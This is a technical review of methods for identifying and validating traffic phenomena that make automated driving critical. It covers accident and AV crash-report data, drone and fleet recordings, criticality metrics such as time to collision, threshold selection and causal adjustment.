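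In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in the United States with those of human drivers. Darkness was present in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human drivers'. The cars may have trouble in the dark, or robotaxis may do more of their driving at night. As Teoh et al. point out, the percentages do not show how likely a crash is in the dark without data on the distance driven at different times of day.

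Neurohr and colleagues consider the risk values one way to estimate association, the loop's second step. They also note that the ranking essentially reflects how often the phenomena occur. The values are well suited to setting priorities, since it makes sense to start with the phenomena involved in most injuries. However, they are incomplete evidence that a candidate is a criticality phenomenon without exposure data.

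Researchers can measure exposure by using drones, roadside sensors or instrumented cars to record how often a phenomenon occurs in ordinary traffic. Alternatively, investigators could return to each accident site a week later, at the same time of day, and note whether the view is obstructed. If occlusion were less common on these visits than at the time of the accidents, this would suggest that it raises the danger. The method would not work for permanent features such as tram rails or junctions.

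A third method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the accidents themselves to estimate how common a phenomenon is in ordinary traffic. For example, if a car is hit from behind while waiting at a red light, an obstructed view to the side can hardly have contributed. The share of such cars with an obstructed view would therefore approximate the share in ordinary traffic, at least near traffic lights.

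All these methods require the phenomenon to be defined the same way in the accident data and the exposure data. The 62% for occlusion that Westhofen and colleagues found in drone recordings therefore cannot serve as the exposure for the 22.9% in GIDAS, and comparing the two would wrongly suggest that occlusion protects people.

### What injury accidents leave out

GIDAS contains only accidents in which someone was injured, so it has no near misses and no situations that people handle easily but an automated vehicle might not. In January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes this as one of several such incidents that the board is monitoring. A "stationary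 school bus" is an obvious candidate phenomenon, but a database of injury accidents would not contain an event like this.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that the records also depend partly on what the people involved remember. Memory is especially unreliable for occlusion. A driver who has hit a pedestrian may honestly believe that a parked van blocked the view, and has a reason to say so. Someone who never noticed the van will not mention it, although investigators may still find it at the scene.

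Another problem is that nearly all the drivers were human. Alcohol, fatigue and distraction caused some of their accidents, so the figure of 189 accidents with occlusion per billion kilometres also reflects how attentive people are. The matrix has no column for camera or lidar errors.

Finally, the data are old. Petzold and colleagues counted about 38,300 accidents in GIDAS in June 2020, only slightly fewer than the study had available, so most of the study's cases probably date from before that summer. Germany had allowed electric scooters on its roads only a year earlier, so a phenomenon involving them would hardly show up in the data, even if it is common today.

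### Crash reports of automated vehicles

Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles address some of these gaps. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report such crashes. At first, companies had to report any physical contact, however slight. In June 2025 the agency raised the thresholds to roughly the level at which people report a crash to the police, so the numbers before and after that date are not comparable.

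A single report can confirm that a phenomenon matters for automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time and suffered minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) adds that the child was nine years old and that nobody was in the car. An analyst could record an occluded pedestrian, a running child, a double-parked vehicle and a school at drop-off time, most of which were already on lists drawn up for human-driven traffic. The school and the children nearby were noticeable before the child appeared, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given their presence.

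Researchers have to clean the data before looking for patterns. Companies often file several reports on the same crash. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records from 2021–2024 to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these to the police.

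*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in reports from all companies with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This comparison does not require data on distance driven, which most companies do not publish. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share depending on the definitions. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is better supported because Jang could check it against coded fields in the reports.

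In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was usually in front. In the more severe ones, it hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles. These patterns suggest candidate phenomena such as "close follower behind an automated vehicle" and "automated vehicle stationary in moving traffic".

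Rear-end strikes by other vehicles can make up a larger share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, even if they happen no more often per mile. Teoh and colleagues knew how far Waymo's cars had driven, so they could calculate rates. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, although the difference was not statistically significant. These crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's total partly because its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

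The reports contain much less detail than GIDAS. The federal file used in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) has 137 columns, including the movements of both vehicles before the crash and the areas of contact. That study used clustering and association rule mining, which can find recurring combinations of factors without a list of candidates. A rule has the form "if A is present, B is usually present too". In the GIDAS data, for example, trajectories intersect in 80% of accidents with occlusion, compared with 55% of all accidents. The method can reveal combinations that experts have overlooked, but only among the recorded factors.

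Other factors may appear only in the free text, which the companies write themselves. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assign each text to a crash type. Its assignments matched the coded fields in 74% of the cases that could be checked, but it recognised only 7 of the 26 cases in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. Jang attributes this to the way the companies describe the events.

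The texts also leave out important facts. In 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the text did not mention the airbag. Companies may well also omit details such as a parked van that blocked the view, so searching these texts for occlusion would give only a minimum count.

Reporting practices can even produce false phenomena. When Jang counted a crash as severe if any vehicle had been towed, reversing appeared to be about ten times as common in the driverless vehicles' severe crashes as in those of human drivers. But companies often tow an automated vehicle because it cannot continue by itself, even if it has little damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained. An analyst relying on the first result would have added reversing to the catalogue because of how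 companies use towing.

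## Finding phenomena in driving data from fleets, drones and roadside sensors

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain near misses and the uneventful drives that accident databases lack. An analyst can search them for every occurrence of a catalogued phenomenon, such as occlusion. The analyst can also start from a situation that a criticality metric marks as dangerous and check whether a catalogued phenomenon explains it. If none does, the situation may contain a new candidate phenomenon.

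### Searching recordings for known phenomena

Westhofen and colleagues tested an automatic search for phenomena on inD, a drone dataset with the paths of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Aachen. They selected four short recordings from each intersection, which together lasted three minutes and included 361 road users. A program took one scene per second, 183 in all, and translated each into the vocabulary of A.U.T.O., VVM's traffic ontology. The reasoner Pellet then inferred which phenomena were present, using the 16 formal definitions available.

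The main technical difficulty was the number of objects. A busy scene may contain 80 road users and 200 parts of the road and its surroundings. At three scenes per second, half a minute of traffic produces 280 × 90 = 25,200 individuals and more than 600 million possible pairs. Most of these pairs are irrelevant, because a lane in one scene has no spatial relation to a car in another. The program therefore reasons about each scene separately. For phenomena that unfold over time, it then joins the scenes but keeps only the objects needed for the time-dependent definitions.

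Even so, the team left time-dependent phenomena, including the cyclist who rides over a pedestrian crossing, out of the 16-recording evaluation because of the amount of data. Westhofen and colleagues say that Pellet uses a lot of time and memory, but they give no run times.

The program recognised phenomena 114,922 times, or 628 times per scene. The table shows how often it recognised seven of them, per road user and scene:

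| Phenomenon | Intersection 1 | Intersection 2 | Intersection 3 | Intersection 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded traffic infrastructure | 21.8 | 13.1 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| Occlusion | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| Occluded pedestrian | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| High relative speed | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.99 |
| Small distance | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Intersecting planned paths | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
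| Strong braking | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Values can exceed 1 because several things can be hidden from one road user at once. Intersection 2 stands out for its occluded pedestrians, which suggests more people walk there or more objects block the view. But most recognitions concern hidden infrastructure, and Westhofen and colleagues themselves question whether the definitions are specific enough.

In one conflict that they examined closely, a car approaches an intersection while a pedestrian stands behind parked vehicles. The driver brakes hard when the pedestrian appears. The program detected that the car and the pedestrian were hidden from each other, that their relative speed was high, that the car was passing parked vehicles, and later that the pedestrian was close. It missed the hard braking because the car decelerated at just under the 4.61 m/s² threshold. Nobody compared the program's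 output with human labels, so its overall error rate is unknown.

The team also looked for relations between phenomena in the results. Only eight of the 1,386 pairings of a car and a pedestrian had intersecting paths, and seven of these involved occlusion. Since 62% of all pairings involved occlusion, seven or more out of eight would occur by chance about one time in eight. The phi coefficient between occlusion and intersecting paths was 0.04, far below the 0.27 for a similar pair in the GIDAS accidents. Small distances began on average 0.87 seconds after occlusions, which is consistent with occlusion coming first, but the standard deviation was 5.83 seconds, so the order must often have been reversed.

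### Starting from critical situations

The opposite search needs a metric such as time to collision, which is the time until two road users would collide if both kept moving as they are. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of an encounter between two vehicles in which the time to collision fell to 0.6 seconds. The deceleration required to avoid a crash reached 11.8 m/s², more than the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The vehicles still completed the manoeuvre, so that figure was presumably based on movements that the drivers did not make. The program had also found an occlusion between the two vehicles before the encounter, which could count as an explanation.

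With more than 600 recognitions per scene, almost every critical situation will contain some catalogued phenomenon. If any such phenomenon counted as an explanation, almost none of these situations would remain unexplained. An analyst should accept a phenomenon as an explanation only if it involves the road users in the conflict and begins before the conflict does. Entries such as "small distance" and "strong braking" should not count, because they largely restate what the metric has measured.

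In a diagram of the loop, Neurohr asks whether all phenomena in the data have been explained, and if not, tells the analyst to acquire data or update the tools. In practice, the analyst could work through the unexplained situations as follows:

1. Check the measurement. A tracking error can move a vehicle into the next lane and create a conflict that never took place.
2. Check the definitions. A catalogued phenomenon may have been present but just below its threshold, like the hard braking in Aachen. It may also have no formal definition yet, like most of VVM's phenomena.
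3. Check what the data can show. If a car slides at a junction and the recording contains no information about the road surface, reduced friction remains a possible explanation. The analyst then needs other data.
4. Watch the remaining situations and group similar ones. Suppose several drivers brake hard for pedestrians who never leave the pavement, and the video shows that the pedestrians were hailing taxis. The analyst could propose "pedestrian gesturing at the kerb" (an invented example).
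5. Compare the proposal with the catalogue, since it may be a special case of "pedestrian with unclear intention".
6. Define it formally and search all the recordings for it, including the uneventful ones. If people gesture at the kerb just as often when nobody brakes, the candidate has little support.

The sixth step is again a search for a known phenomenon, so the two approaches depend on each other. Conflicts indicate which phenomena to look for, and the full recordings show how common they are.

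The method finds only phenomena that disturb the recorded traffic. Human drivers pass a photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus without reacting, so metrics calculated from their movements will not reveal it. To find phenomena that affect automated vehicles, analysts have to examine recordings of those vehicles for other signs of trouble, such as braking for no reason or violating a safety requirement.

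### What each kind of recording can show

No single type of recording is enough to find all phenomena. Neurohr and colleagues compare several types and conclude that an analyst needs many of them for a representative sample. The table combines their examples with others from the VVM work.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness | Example of a phenomenon it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Paths of all road users in view, without influencing them | Short flights, usually in good weather | Hail |
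| Roadside sensor | Weeks or months at one place | No variation in permanent features | Effect of intersecting tram rails |
| Instrumented or fleet vehicle | Sensor data and the vehicle's own dynamics | Limited view and errors in perception | Pedestrian in a carnival costume whom the software does not detect |

Drone footage is useful for following chains of events. For example, a hidden pedestrian steps out, a car brakes, and the car behind almost hits it. A camera in the first car might record the pedestrian but not the near-collision behind. However, drone footage does not show how slippery the road is.

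A roadside sensor can keep recording through rain and darkness. But fixed features of the site, such as tram rails or a nearby kindergarten or retirement home, are present in every situation it records, so the analyst has no situations without them for comparison. Comparing several sites helps, but they will also differ in traffic volume, layout and many other ways.

A suitably equipped vehicle can record wheel slip, tyre pressure and tyre temperature, which Neurohr and colleagues list among the quantities needed to study the effect of reduced friction. If the vehicle drives itself, its planning software also supplies the intended steering and acceleration. Drone footage doesn't directly show what a human driver intends.

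But the vehicle's list of surrounding objects comes from its own perception software. If the software does not detect a pedestrian, a search for "pedestrian on the roadway" will miss the scene. Engineers can reduce this problem by storing the raw sensor data and reanalysing them with slower, more accurate software. A drone recording of the same scene would also show the pedestrian.

### Lane changes recorded from a car and from the air

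Aerial recordings have their own errors, but they can capture more lane changes per hour than a research car. *From Real-World Traffic Data to Relevant Critical Scenarios* (Lüttner, Neis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on German motorways. A research car with three different drivers collected 857 lane changes in 23 hours near Stuttgart. An ultralight aircraft above the A5 near Karlsruhe recorded 53,476 vehicles and 1,615 lane changes in just over five hours, spread over seven dates. The aircraft recorded more than eight times as many lane changes per hour as the car.

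The aircraft's camera views many vehicles at an angle, so the detection software includes part of a tall vehicle's side in its outline. This makes a lorry appear to reach into the next lane. Lüttner and colleagues estimate that positions are precise to about 0.2 metres from moment to moment, but that each vehicle's position can have a constant offset of about 1 metre. One of their metrics treats a distance below 1 metre as critical, so this offset alone could make a harmless situation look dangerous.

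The offset also affects how a program should detect lane changes. Lüttner and colleagues tested two rules on the car's data, where they knew the true number of lane changes, after adding artificial errors:

- The distance rule reports a lane change when a vehicle is far enough from the centre of its lane. A constant offset makes it unreliable.
- The peak rule looks for a brief rise in the sideways speed. It is sensitive to random noise, but a constant offset hardly matters because the speed does not depend on it.

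The comparison therefore used the peak rule. Lane changes by cars lasted an average of 6.87 seconds in the research vehicle's data and 6.73 seconds in the aircraft's data, so the two sources agree closely for this well-defined manoeuvre.

The team then applied seven criticality metrics to the aerial data. Only headway, the time a vehicle needs to reach the current position of the one ahead, marked a large share of lane changes as critical. It fell below 0.9 seconds in 68.5% of changes to the left and 22.2% of changes to the right. Lüttner and colleagues attribute the difference to overtaking, since drivers who move to the left accelerate and may get close to another vehicle. The duration of the lane change did not affect any of the metrics.

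For criticality analysis, this result is useful mainly as a warning about thresholds. "Overtaking", which explains most of the difference between left and right lane changes, is already in VVM's catalogue. But if a metric marks two thirds of left lane changes as critical, analysts will also have to inspect hundreds of routine manoeuvres. Deciding whether a candidate stays in the catalogue includes choosing the threshold.

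Because dangerous cases are rare in the data, Lüttner and colleagues also produced synthetic ones. They picked one recorded lane change by hand, loaded it into a traffic simulator, and replaced one driver with a behaviour model. They then reduced the model's target gap in five steps. The headway to one of the other vehicles shrank accordingly, but the headway to a faster, overtaking vehicle hardly changed.

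Such variants show how criticality changes with the degree of a known factor, but they can hardly reveal an unknown phenomenon, because the simulator contains only what its developers have modelled. The team used simulated close overtaking to test a function that increases a vehicle's safety margin.

### Checking an automated vehicle's recordings afterwards

For automated vehicles, a violated requirement can replace a critical metric value. Schallau, Schmid and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), tried this with three one-tenth-scale model vehicles that followed each other around an oval track. The researchers recorded 30 laps in about eight minutes and analysed the data afterwards.

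The software cut the recording of each following vehicle into segments wherever the vehicle switched between accelerating and braking. This produced 673 segments for the second vehicle and 622 for the third. For each segment, the software determined the section of the track, the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the acceleration and the steering angle. It also checked formal requirements, for example that a vehicle never brakes harder than 3 m/s².

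The vehicles violated the braking requirement 64 times, mostly in or just before the tight curve. They entered it too fast, ran wide and had to brake hard to stay on the track. Three times, the third vehicle lost contact with the one ahead. An analyst could record "tight curve at high speed" as a triggering condition for this system. It would be unsurprising as a criticality phenomenon, since human drivers have the same problem.

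In another 126 cases, a vehicle failed to send a required message about a change in speed because a programming error made it report increases but not decreases. The programming error does not belong in a catalogue of traffic phenomena, although "vehicle brakes without notifying the vehicle behind" might.

Schallau and colleagues obtained these findings without designing any test scenarios, which is the method's main attraction. But the experiment was much easier than road traffic, because cameras around the track measured every position precisely and no other road users were present. The team also chose several thresholds from its own experience. The software can describe a failure only with the features that engineers have listed. If a reflection on the floor had made the vehicles brake, the software would still have reported a location on the track, and a person would have had to find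 the reason.

### Searching large fleets for rare events

Much larger collections of data exist, but almost everything in them is routine. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a selection of rare scenes, such as drivers evading an out-of-control motorcycle, that made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million miles of driving, or about 1,900 miles if the share refers to distance. The paper proposes giving each stretch of recording a risk score based on both the physical danger and the danger a driver would perceive, so that analysts can start with the highest scores.

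Critical interactions are also rare in drone data. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a dataset from signalised intersections in several cities, describes them as extremely sparse. It therefore labels different kinds of risk so that researchers can classify unusual cases consistently.

Engineers usually search fleet data for combinations of simple events. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes StreetWise, a method from the Dutch research organisation TNO. StreetWise first tags activities such as a lane change or braking, then combines the tags with information such as the road layout to extract scenarios. It then describes each scenario with parameters and calculates how often particular values occur. An analyst could use these frequencies as exposure data, provided the available tags can describe the phenomenon.

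Free-text search removes the need to write such rules. *SMc2f* (2026) addresses a challenge in which a program has to find situations from text descriptions in 1,000 driving logs of 15 seconds each, or just over four hours of driving. Free-text search would let analysts look for the many catalogue entries that have no formal definition. However, the program would have to interpret phrases such as "pedestrian close to the road", which would bring back the ambiguity that formal definitions remove, so this kind of search is better suited to finding examples than to counting them.

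### How recording triggers distort the data

A single vehicle can generate terabytes of data per hour, so many vehicles cannot store it all. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes software that evaluates the data on board and keeps only segments that appear new, uncertain or critical. This selection reduces storage and labelling and makes rare events easier to find, but it also changes which phenomena appear to be associated with danger in the stored data.

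Suppose a fleet drives for 100,000 minutes. There is fog in 1% of them, and the car brakes hard in 1% of them, whether or not it is foggy:

| | Hard braking | No hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10 | 990 |
| No fog | 990 | 98,010 |

In these invented data, fog and hard braking are unrelated. If the cars save a minute only when they brake hard or their perception is uncertain, which always happens in fog, they delete the 98,010 minutes with neither fog nor hard braking. In the saved data, the cars brake hard in 1% of the minutes with fog and 100% of those without, so fog appears to prevent hard braking almost completely.

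Saved segments can still reveal a new candidate phenomenon, since one clear example is enough to propose it. To estimate its association with criticality, the analyst also needs data recorded independently of the trigger. The vehicles could save a small random sample of all driving minutes and count how long they drive in fog, in rain or past parked vehicles, even when they delete the recording. A random sample would also contain some situations where the software was confident but wrong, which a trigger based on uncertainty would miss.

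### Representative samples and access to company data

Removing triggers does not make a sample representative. Roadside sensor data can represent one place during the months the sensor operates. Neurohr and colleagues recommend repeated drone flights over the same area because each flight is short. Neither source allows an analyst to generalise from four intersections in Aachen to all German cities. The research car data from near Stuttgart came from three people driving the same vehicle, so Lüttner and colleagues used only the aerial data for their criticality metrics.

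Fleets cover more places, but their recordings have their own bias. Robotaxis operate where their company offers a service and stop when the weather exceeds their limits, so their recordings may contain few icy roads. Neurohr and colleagues ask data collectors to document, at a minimum, whether their data are representative. For a fleet, this would include documenting the routes, times, weather limits, software versions and recording triggers.

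Outside researchers rarely see such details because the companies that run the fleets control the recordings. de Gelder and colleagues describe two developments that could improve access. The safety assessment proposed at the UN includes monitoring after approval, with a way for manufacturers and regulators to share newly discovered scenarios. The European research project SUNRISE is developing a system for querying several scenario databases.

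Both would provide extracted scenarios, which are enough for finding more examples of occlusion but less suitable for discovering new phenomena, because someone has already decided what to extract. A company could instead run the catalogue's formal definitions on its own recordings and publish how often each phenomenon occurs and how many critical situations none of the phenomena explain. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of those unexplained situations unless an independent assessor could watch the recordings.

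## Deciding whether a candidate stays in the catalogue

Traffic rules, experts, accident records and driving data supply more candidates than a usable catalogue can hold. In the loop of Neurohr and colleagues, as extended by Koopmann and colleagues, the analyst narrows them down by answering four questions in order. Is the candidate associated with higher measured criticality? Does an existing causal relation explain the association? If not, does a new causal model explain it? Is the causal effect large enough to matter? If a new model does not explain the association, the analyst improves or discards the model but keeps the candidate.

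Koopmann and colleagues also let a candidate pass the first question if experts declare it relevant, even if the data show no association. This exception is important because the data-based answer depends on a criticality metric and a threshold, and either can be wrong.

### Two metrics and one scene

The best-known criticality metric, time to collision (TTC), has the following formula:

TTC(A₁, A₂, t) = min({s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t+s), p₂(t+s)) = 0} ∪ {∞})

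Here p₁ and p₂ are the predicted positions of two road users, usually assuming that both keep their speed and direction, and d is the distance between them. If the predicted distance never reaches zero, TTC is infinite.

Predictive encroachment time (PrET) compares the times s₁ and s₂ at which the two road users would reach the same point:

PrET(A₁, A₂, t) = min({|s₁ − s₂| : p₁(t+s₁) = p₂(t+s₂), s₁, s₂ ≥ 0} ∪ {∞})

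An older metric, post-encroachment time, measures the time gap that actually occurred. If a cyclist stops just short of a passing car and waits five seconds before riding on, the measured gap exceeds five seconds and the encounter looks harmless. VVM's researchers therefore based PrET on a prediction.

Suppose a car at 10 m/s and a cyclist at 5 m/s approach a junction at right angles. The car is 20 metres from the point where their paths cross and would reach it after 2 seconds. The cyclist is 12.5 metres from it and would reach it after 2.5 seconds, so PrET is 0.5 seconds. If both are modelled as points, TTC is infinite, because they are never in the same place at the same time. With realistic outlines (4.5 by 1.8 metres for the car, 1.8 by 0.6 for the bicycle), they would touch after 2.14 seconds.

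The table compares this scene with two others at the same speeds. It includes two later variants of PrET.

| Car and cyclist reach the crossing point after | TTC, points | TTC, outlines | PrET | Scaled PrET | Duration-dependent PrET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s and 2.5 s | ∞ | 2.14 s | 0.5 s | 2.25 s² | 2 s² |
| 2 s and 3 s | ∞ | ∞ | 1 s | 5 s² | 2 s² |
| 20 s and 20 s | 20 s | 19.7 s | 0 s | 0 s² | 20 s² |

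TTC and PrET each give a wrong result in one scene. In the second scene, TTC is infinite because nobody collides, although the cyclist passes about 0.4 seconds behind the car. In the third, PrET is zero, the most critical value possible, although both road users have 20 seconds to react.

Scaled PrET, |s₁² − s₂²|, is meant to correct this by giving higher values to distant encounters, but it is still zero when the two times are equal. The master's thesis *Application of Evolutionary Algorithms to Analyze Criticality in Urban Traffic Scenarios* (Fehnker, 2022) solved this by multiplying the gap by the earlier arrival time and counting each factor as at least one second. If both are below one second, the larger one counts. This version rates the third scene as harmless, but it no longer distinguishes the first two.

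### Choosing a metric

Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) review the existing metrics in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* and propose a procedure for choosing among them. The analyst describes the application, derives the properties a metric needs for it, and then compares these with the documented properties of each metric. The properties include the type of scenario, the required inputs, sensitivity (how many critical situations the metric flags) and specificity (how many harmless ones it does not flag).

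TTC suits one car following another in a lane, but it misses many conflicts at junctions, as in the scene above. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend combining several metrics, so that few critical situations go undetected. They compiled the review from their own experience in several fields instead of searching the literature systematically, so it may have gaps. According to its companion website, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, a detailed analysis of the specific application is mandatory.

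A metric's sensitivity matters most when deciding whether to keep a candidate, because a missed danger can lead the analyst to discard a real phenomenon. Speed of calculation hardly matters, since the analyst works with recorded data. Koopmann and colleagues applied the procedure to reduced road friction. They accepted medium specificity but required high sensitivity and a metric that accounts for how hard the car can brake and steer. Fifteen metrics qualified. TTC did not, and its formula doesn't include friction, so it gives the same value on ice as on dry asphalt.

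VVM also developed new metrics. The Evasion Threat Metrics come close to the project's definition of criticality, which depends on the options still available. A program predicts many combinations of braking and steering and calculates the smallest distance to the other road user. If a collision is unavoidable, it estimates the probability of injury. However, Neurohr and colleagues report that metrics based on predicted behaviour produce false alarms and miss conflicts at urban junctions if they rely on maps with fixed lanes.

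### Setting a threshold

To count critical situations, the analyst needs a threshold. Typical values for TTC range from one to three seconds, so two analysts with the same data can reach very different counts. One way to choose a value is to have people label a set of situations as critical or uncritical and compare the labels with the metric:

- Sensitivity = critical situations flagged / all critical situations
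- Specificity = uncritical situations not flagged / all uncritical situations
- Youden's J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A higher TTC threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The analyst tries many thresholds and picks the one with the highest J. A perfect metric has a J of 1, and one that flags situations at random has a J of 0.

In VVM's example, the best TTC threshold was 0.24 seconds, with a sensitivity of about 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.94. J is therefore about 0.65. Among 100 critical and 900 uncritical situations, this threshold would flag 71 of the critical ones and 54 of the uncritical ones.

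The example illustrates the procedure but does not provide a usable threshold. At 50 km/h, a car covers only about 3 metres in 0.24 seconds. The labels came from one person, Fehnker, who rated simulated situations in three scenarios by personal impression. According to Neurohr and colleagues, the validation worked in one scenario and failed in the other two. The threshold apparently comes from one of the scenarios where validation failed, because the TTC curve in their review is labelled "Scenario 2", while the results for the validated scenario are labelled "Scenario 1".

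Neurohr and colleagues suggest asking more people. This would average out individual habits, but the answers would still reflect perceived danger, which can differ from the actual risk. For example, a driver who never notices the pedestrian behind a van will not rate the situation as critical.

Errors in the metric also weaken the measured association. Suppose 2% of situations with a candidate are truly critical, compared with 1% of those without it. With the sensitivity and specificity above, the metric would flag 0.02 × 0.71 + 0.98 × 0.06 = 7.3% of the first group and 0.01 × 0.71 + 0.99 × 0.06 = 6.65% of the second. The difference is multiplied by J, shrinking from 1 percentage point to 0.65. The ratio shrinks much more, from 2 to 1.1, because false alarms outnumber truly critical situations in both groups.

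A phenomenon that doubles the danger would therefore appear to raise it by only a tenth. To detect the true difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 2,300 situations in each group with a perfect metric and about 24,000 with this one. A smaller data set could easily show no association, in which case the analyst should collect more data before discarding the candidate.

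### Why association is not enough

A candidate can also pass the first question for the wrong reason. Busy shopping streets have more parked vans and more pedestrians than quiet streets, so occlusion would be correlated with danger to some extent even if hidden pedestrians were no more at risk than visible ones.

In this invented example, half of all situations occur on busy streets and half on quiet ones. Occlusion is present in 80% of the situations on busy streets and 20% of those on quiet streets.

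| | Critical with occlusion | Critical without occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Busy streets | 6% | 4% |
| Quiet streets | 2% | 1% |
| All streets, as observed | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| All streets, adjusted | 4.0% | 2.5% |

The observed danger is more than three times as high with occlusion as without it, but 80% of the situations with occlusion come from busy streets, compared with 20% of those without it. Adjusting the figures to give both kinds of street equal weight, as in the data as a whole, reduces the difference from 3.6 percentage points to 1.5.

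The adjusted figures estimate how critical traffic would be if someone placed an obstruction in every situation and changed nothing else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of intervention as do(X = x). A street with a parked van is more likely to be busy, but putting a van there does not make the street any busier. In a causal graph, the do-operator removes all arrows that lead into X, because the intervention alone determines its value.

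If the graph is correct, the analyst can calculate the result of the intervention from ordinary observations:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) · P(S = s)

S is an adjustment set, a group of variables that accounts for all misleading associations between X and Y. In the example, it contains only the type of street. The set must not include anything that X influences. For instance, adjusting for how late the driver noticed the pedestrian would remove much of the effect of occlusion from the result. The analyst also should not select data by a common effect of two factors, because doing so can create an association where none exists, as in the earlier example of a fleet that stored only recordings with fog or hard braking.

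Experiments would avoid much of this, but Koopmann and colleagues see little scope for them. Researchers may not cover a public road with ice to study its effects. They can run tests on a proving ground, but the results apply to real traffic only if the same causes operate there. Each causal question also needs its own experiment, while one set of observations can be used for many.

### The causal relation and its four questions

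Koopmann and colleagues define a causal relation as a causal graph together with a context. In the graph, arrows lead from possible causes to effects and never form a loop. One node represents the phenomenon, which is either present or absent. Another represents the criticality metric, and no arrows lead out of it. A missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a direct influence, whereas an arrow means only that one is possible.

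The context lists what must be true for the graph to apply, such as the type of road and who is present. A narrow context keeps the graph small but limits where its results are valid. With the two parts in place, the analyst can ask four questions, labelled Q1 to Q4:

- Q1: Do the causes in the graph explain when the phenomenon occurs?
- Q2: How much does the phenomenon raise criticality?
- Q3: How much of the measured criticality does the phenomenon explain?
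- Q4: How much would a safety rule reduce it?

Koopmann and colleagues illustrate the first three with a small invented model of heavy rain and braking distance. For Q2 they report an average causal effect of 0.2 and a relative effect of 1.5, so heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6. For Q3 the result is 0.14, so about 14% of long braking distances would not occur if it never rained heavily.

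The answers to Q2 and Q3 can differ. Black ice has a strong effect when it occurs but accounts for little of a year's criticality, because it is rare. Discarding candidates based on Q3 alone would remove rare but severe dangers from the catalogue.

Q1 is harder to check. Koopmann and colleagues built a second model with the wrong causes of rain, and it still reproduced the frequency of heavy rain exactly. Two finer comparisons revealed the error, with scores of 0.014 and 0.018, where zero would mean perfect agreement. There is no threshold above which such a score is too high, and Koopmann and colleagues regard the scores as guidance for experts. The later decisions in the loop therefore depend on judgement, even though the mathematics behind them is exact.

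### Reduced road friction

Koopmann and colleagues' main example is reduced friction, meaning a coefficient of 0.4 or less. They consider it at a bend or junction without roadworks, in any weather, where no other vehicle affects what the automated car does. This last restriction keeps the graph free of loops. Two drivers at a junction react to each other, so arrows would lead in both directions unless the graph had separate nodes for successive moments.

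The graph has about fifty variables. Simplified, it works as follows:

1. Location, season and weather determine temperature and precipitation, which lead to a wet or icy road.
2. The road's condition and material, leaves or oil on the surface, and the type, pressure and temperature of the tyres determine the friction coefficient.
3. Friction limits how hard the car can brake and steer.
4. The route, speed limit and road layout determine how hard it needs to brake and steer.
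5. The metric compares what the car needs with what is available.

For braking, this comparison is the Brake Threat Number, the required deceleration divided by the available deceleration. If it is above 1, the car cannot brake as hard as its driving task requires. A car travelling at 50 km/h that has to stop at a line 30 metres away needs a deceleration of v²/2d = 13.9² / 60 ≈ 3.2 m/s².

| Road surface | Friction coefficient | Available deceleration | Brake Threat Number |
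|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 0.41 |
| Reduced friction | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 0.82 |
| Ice | 0.1 | 1.0 m/s² | 3.3 |

TTC would be infinite in all three cases, because there is nobody to collide with.

To estimate the causal effect from real drives, engineers do not have to record all fifty variables. Software found an adjustment set of nine:

- tyre type, wet grip, pressure and temperature
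- speed, wheel slip and slip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it moves)
- planned steering and planned acceleration

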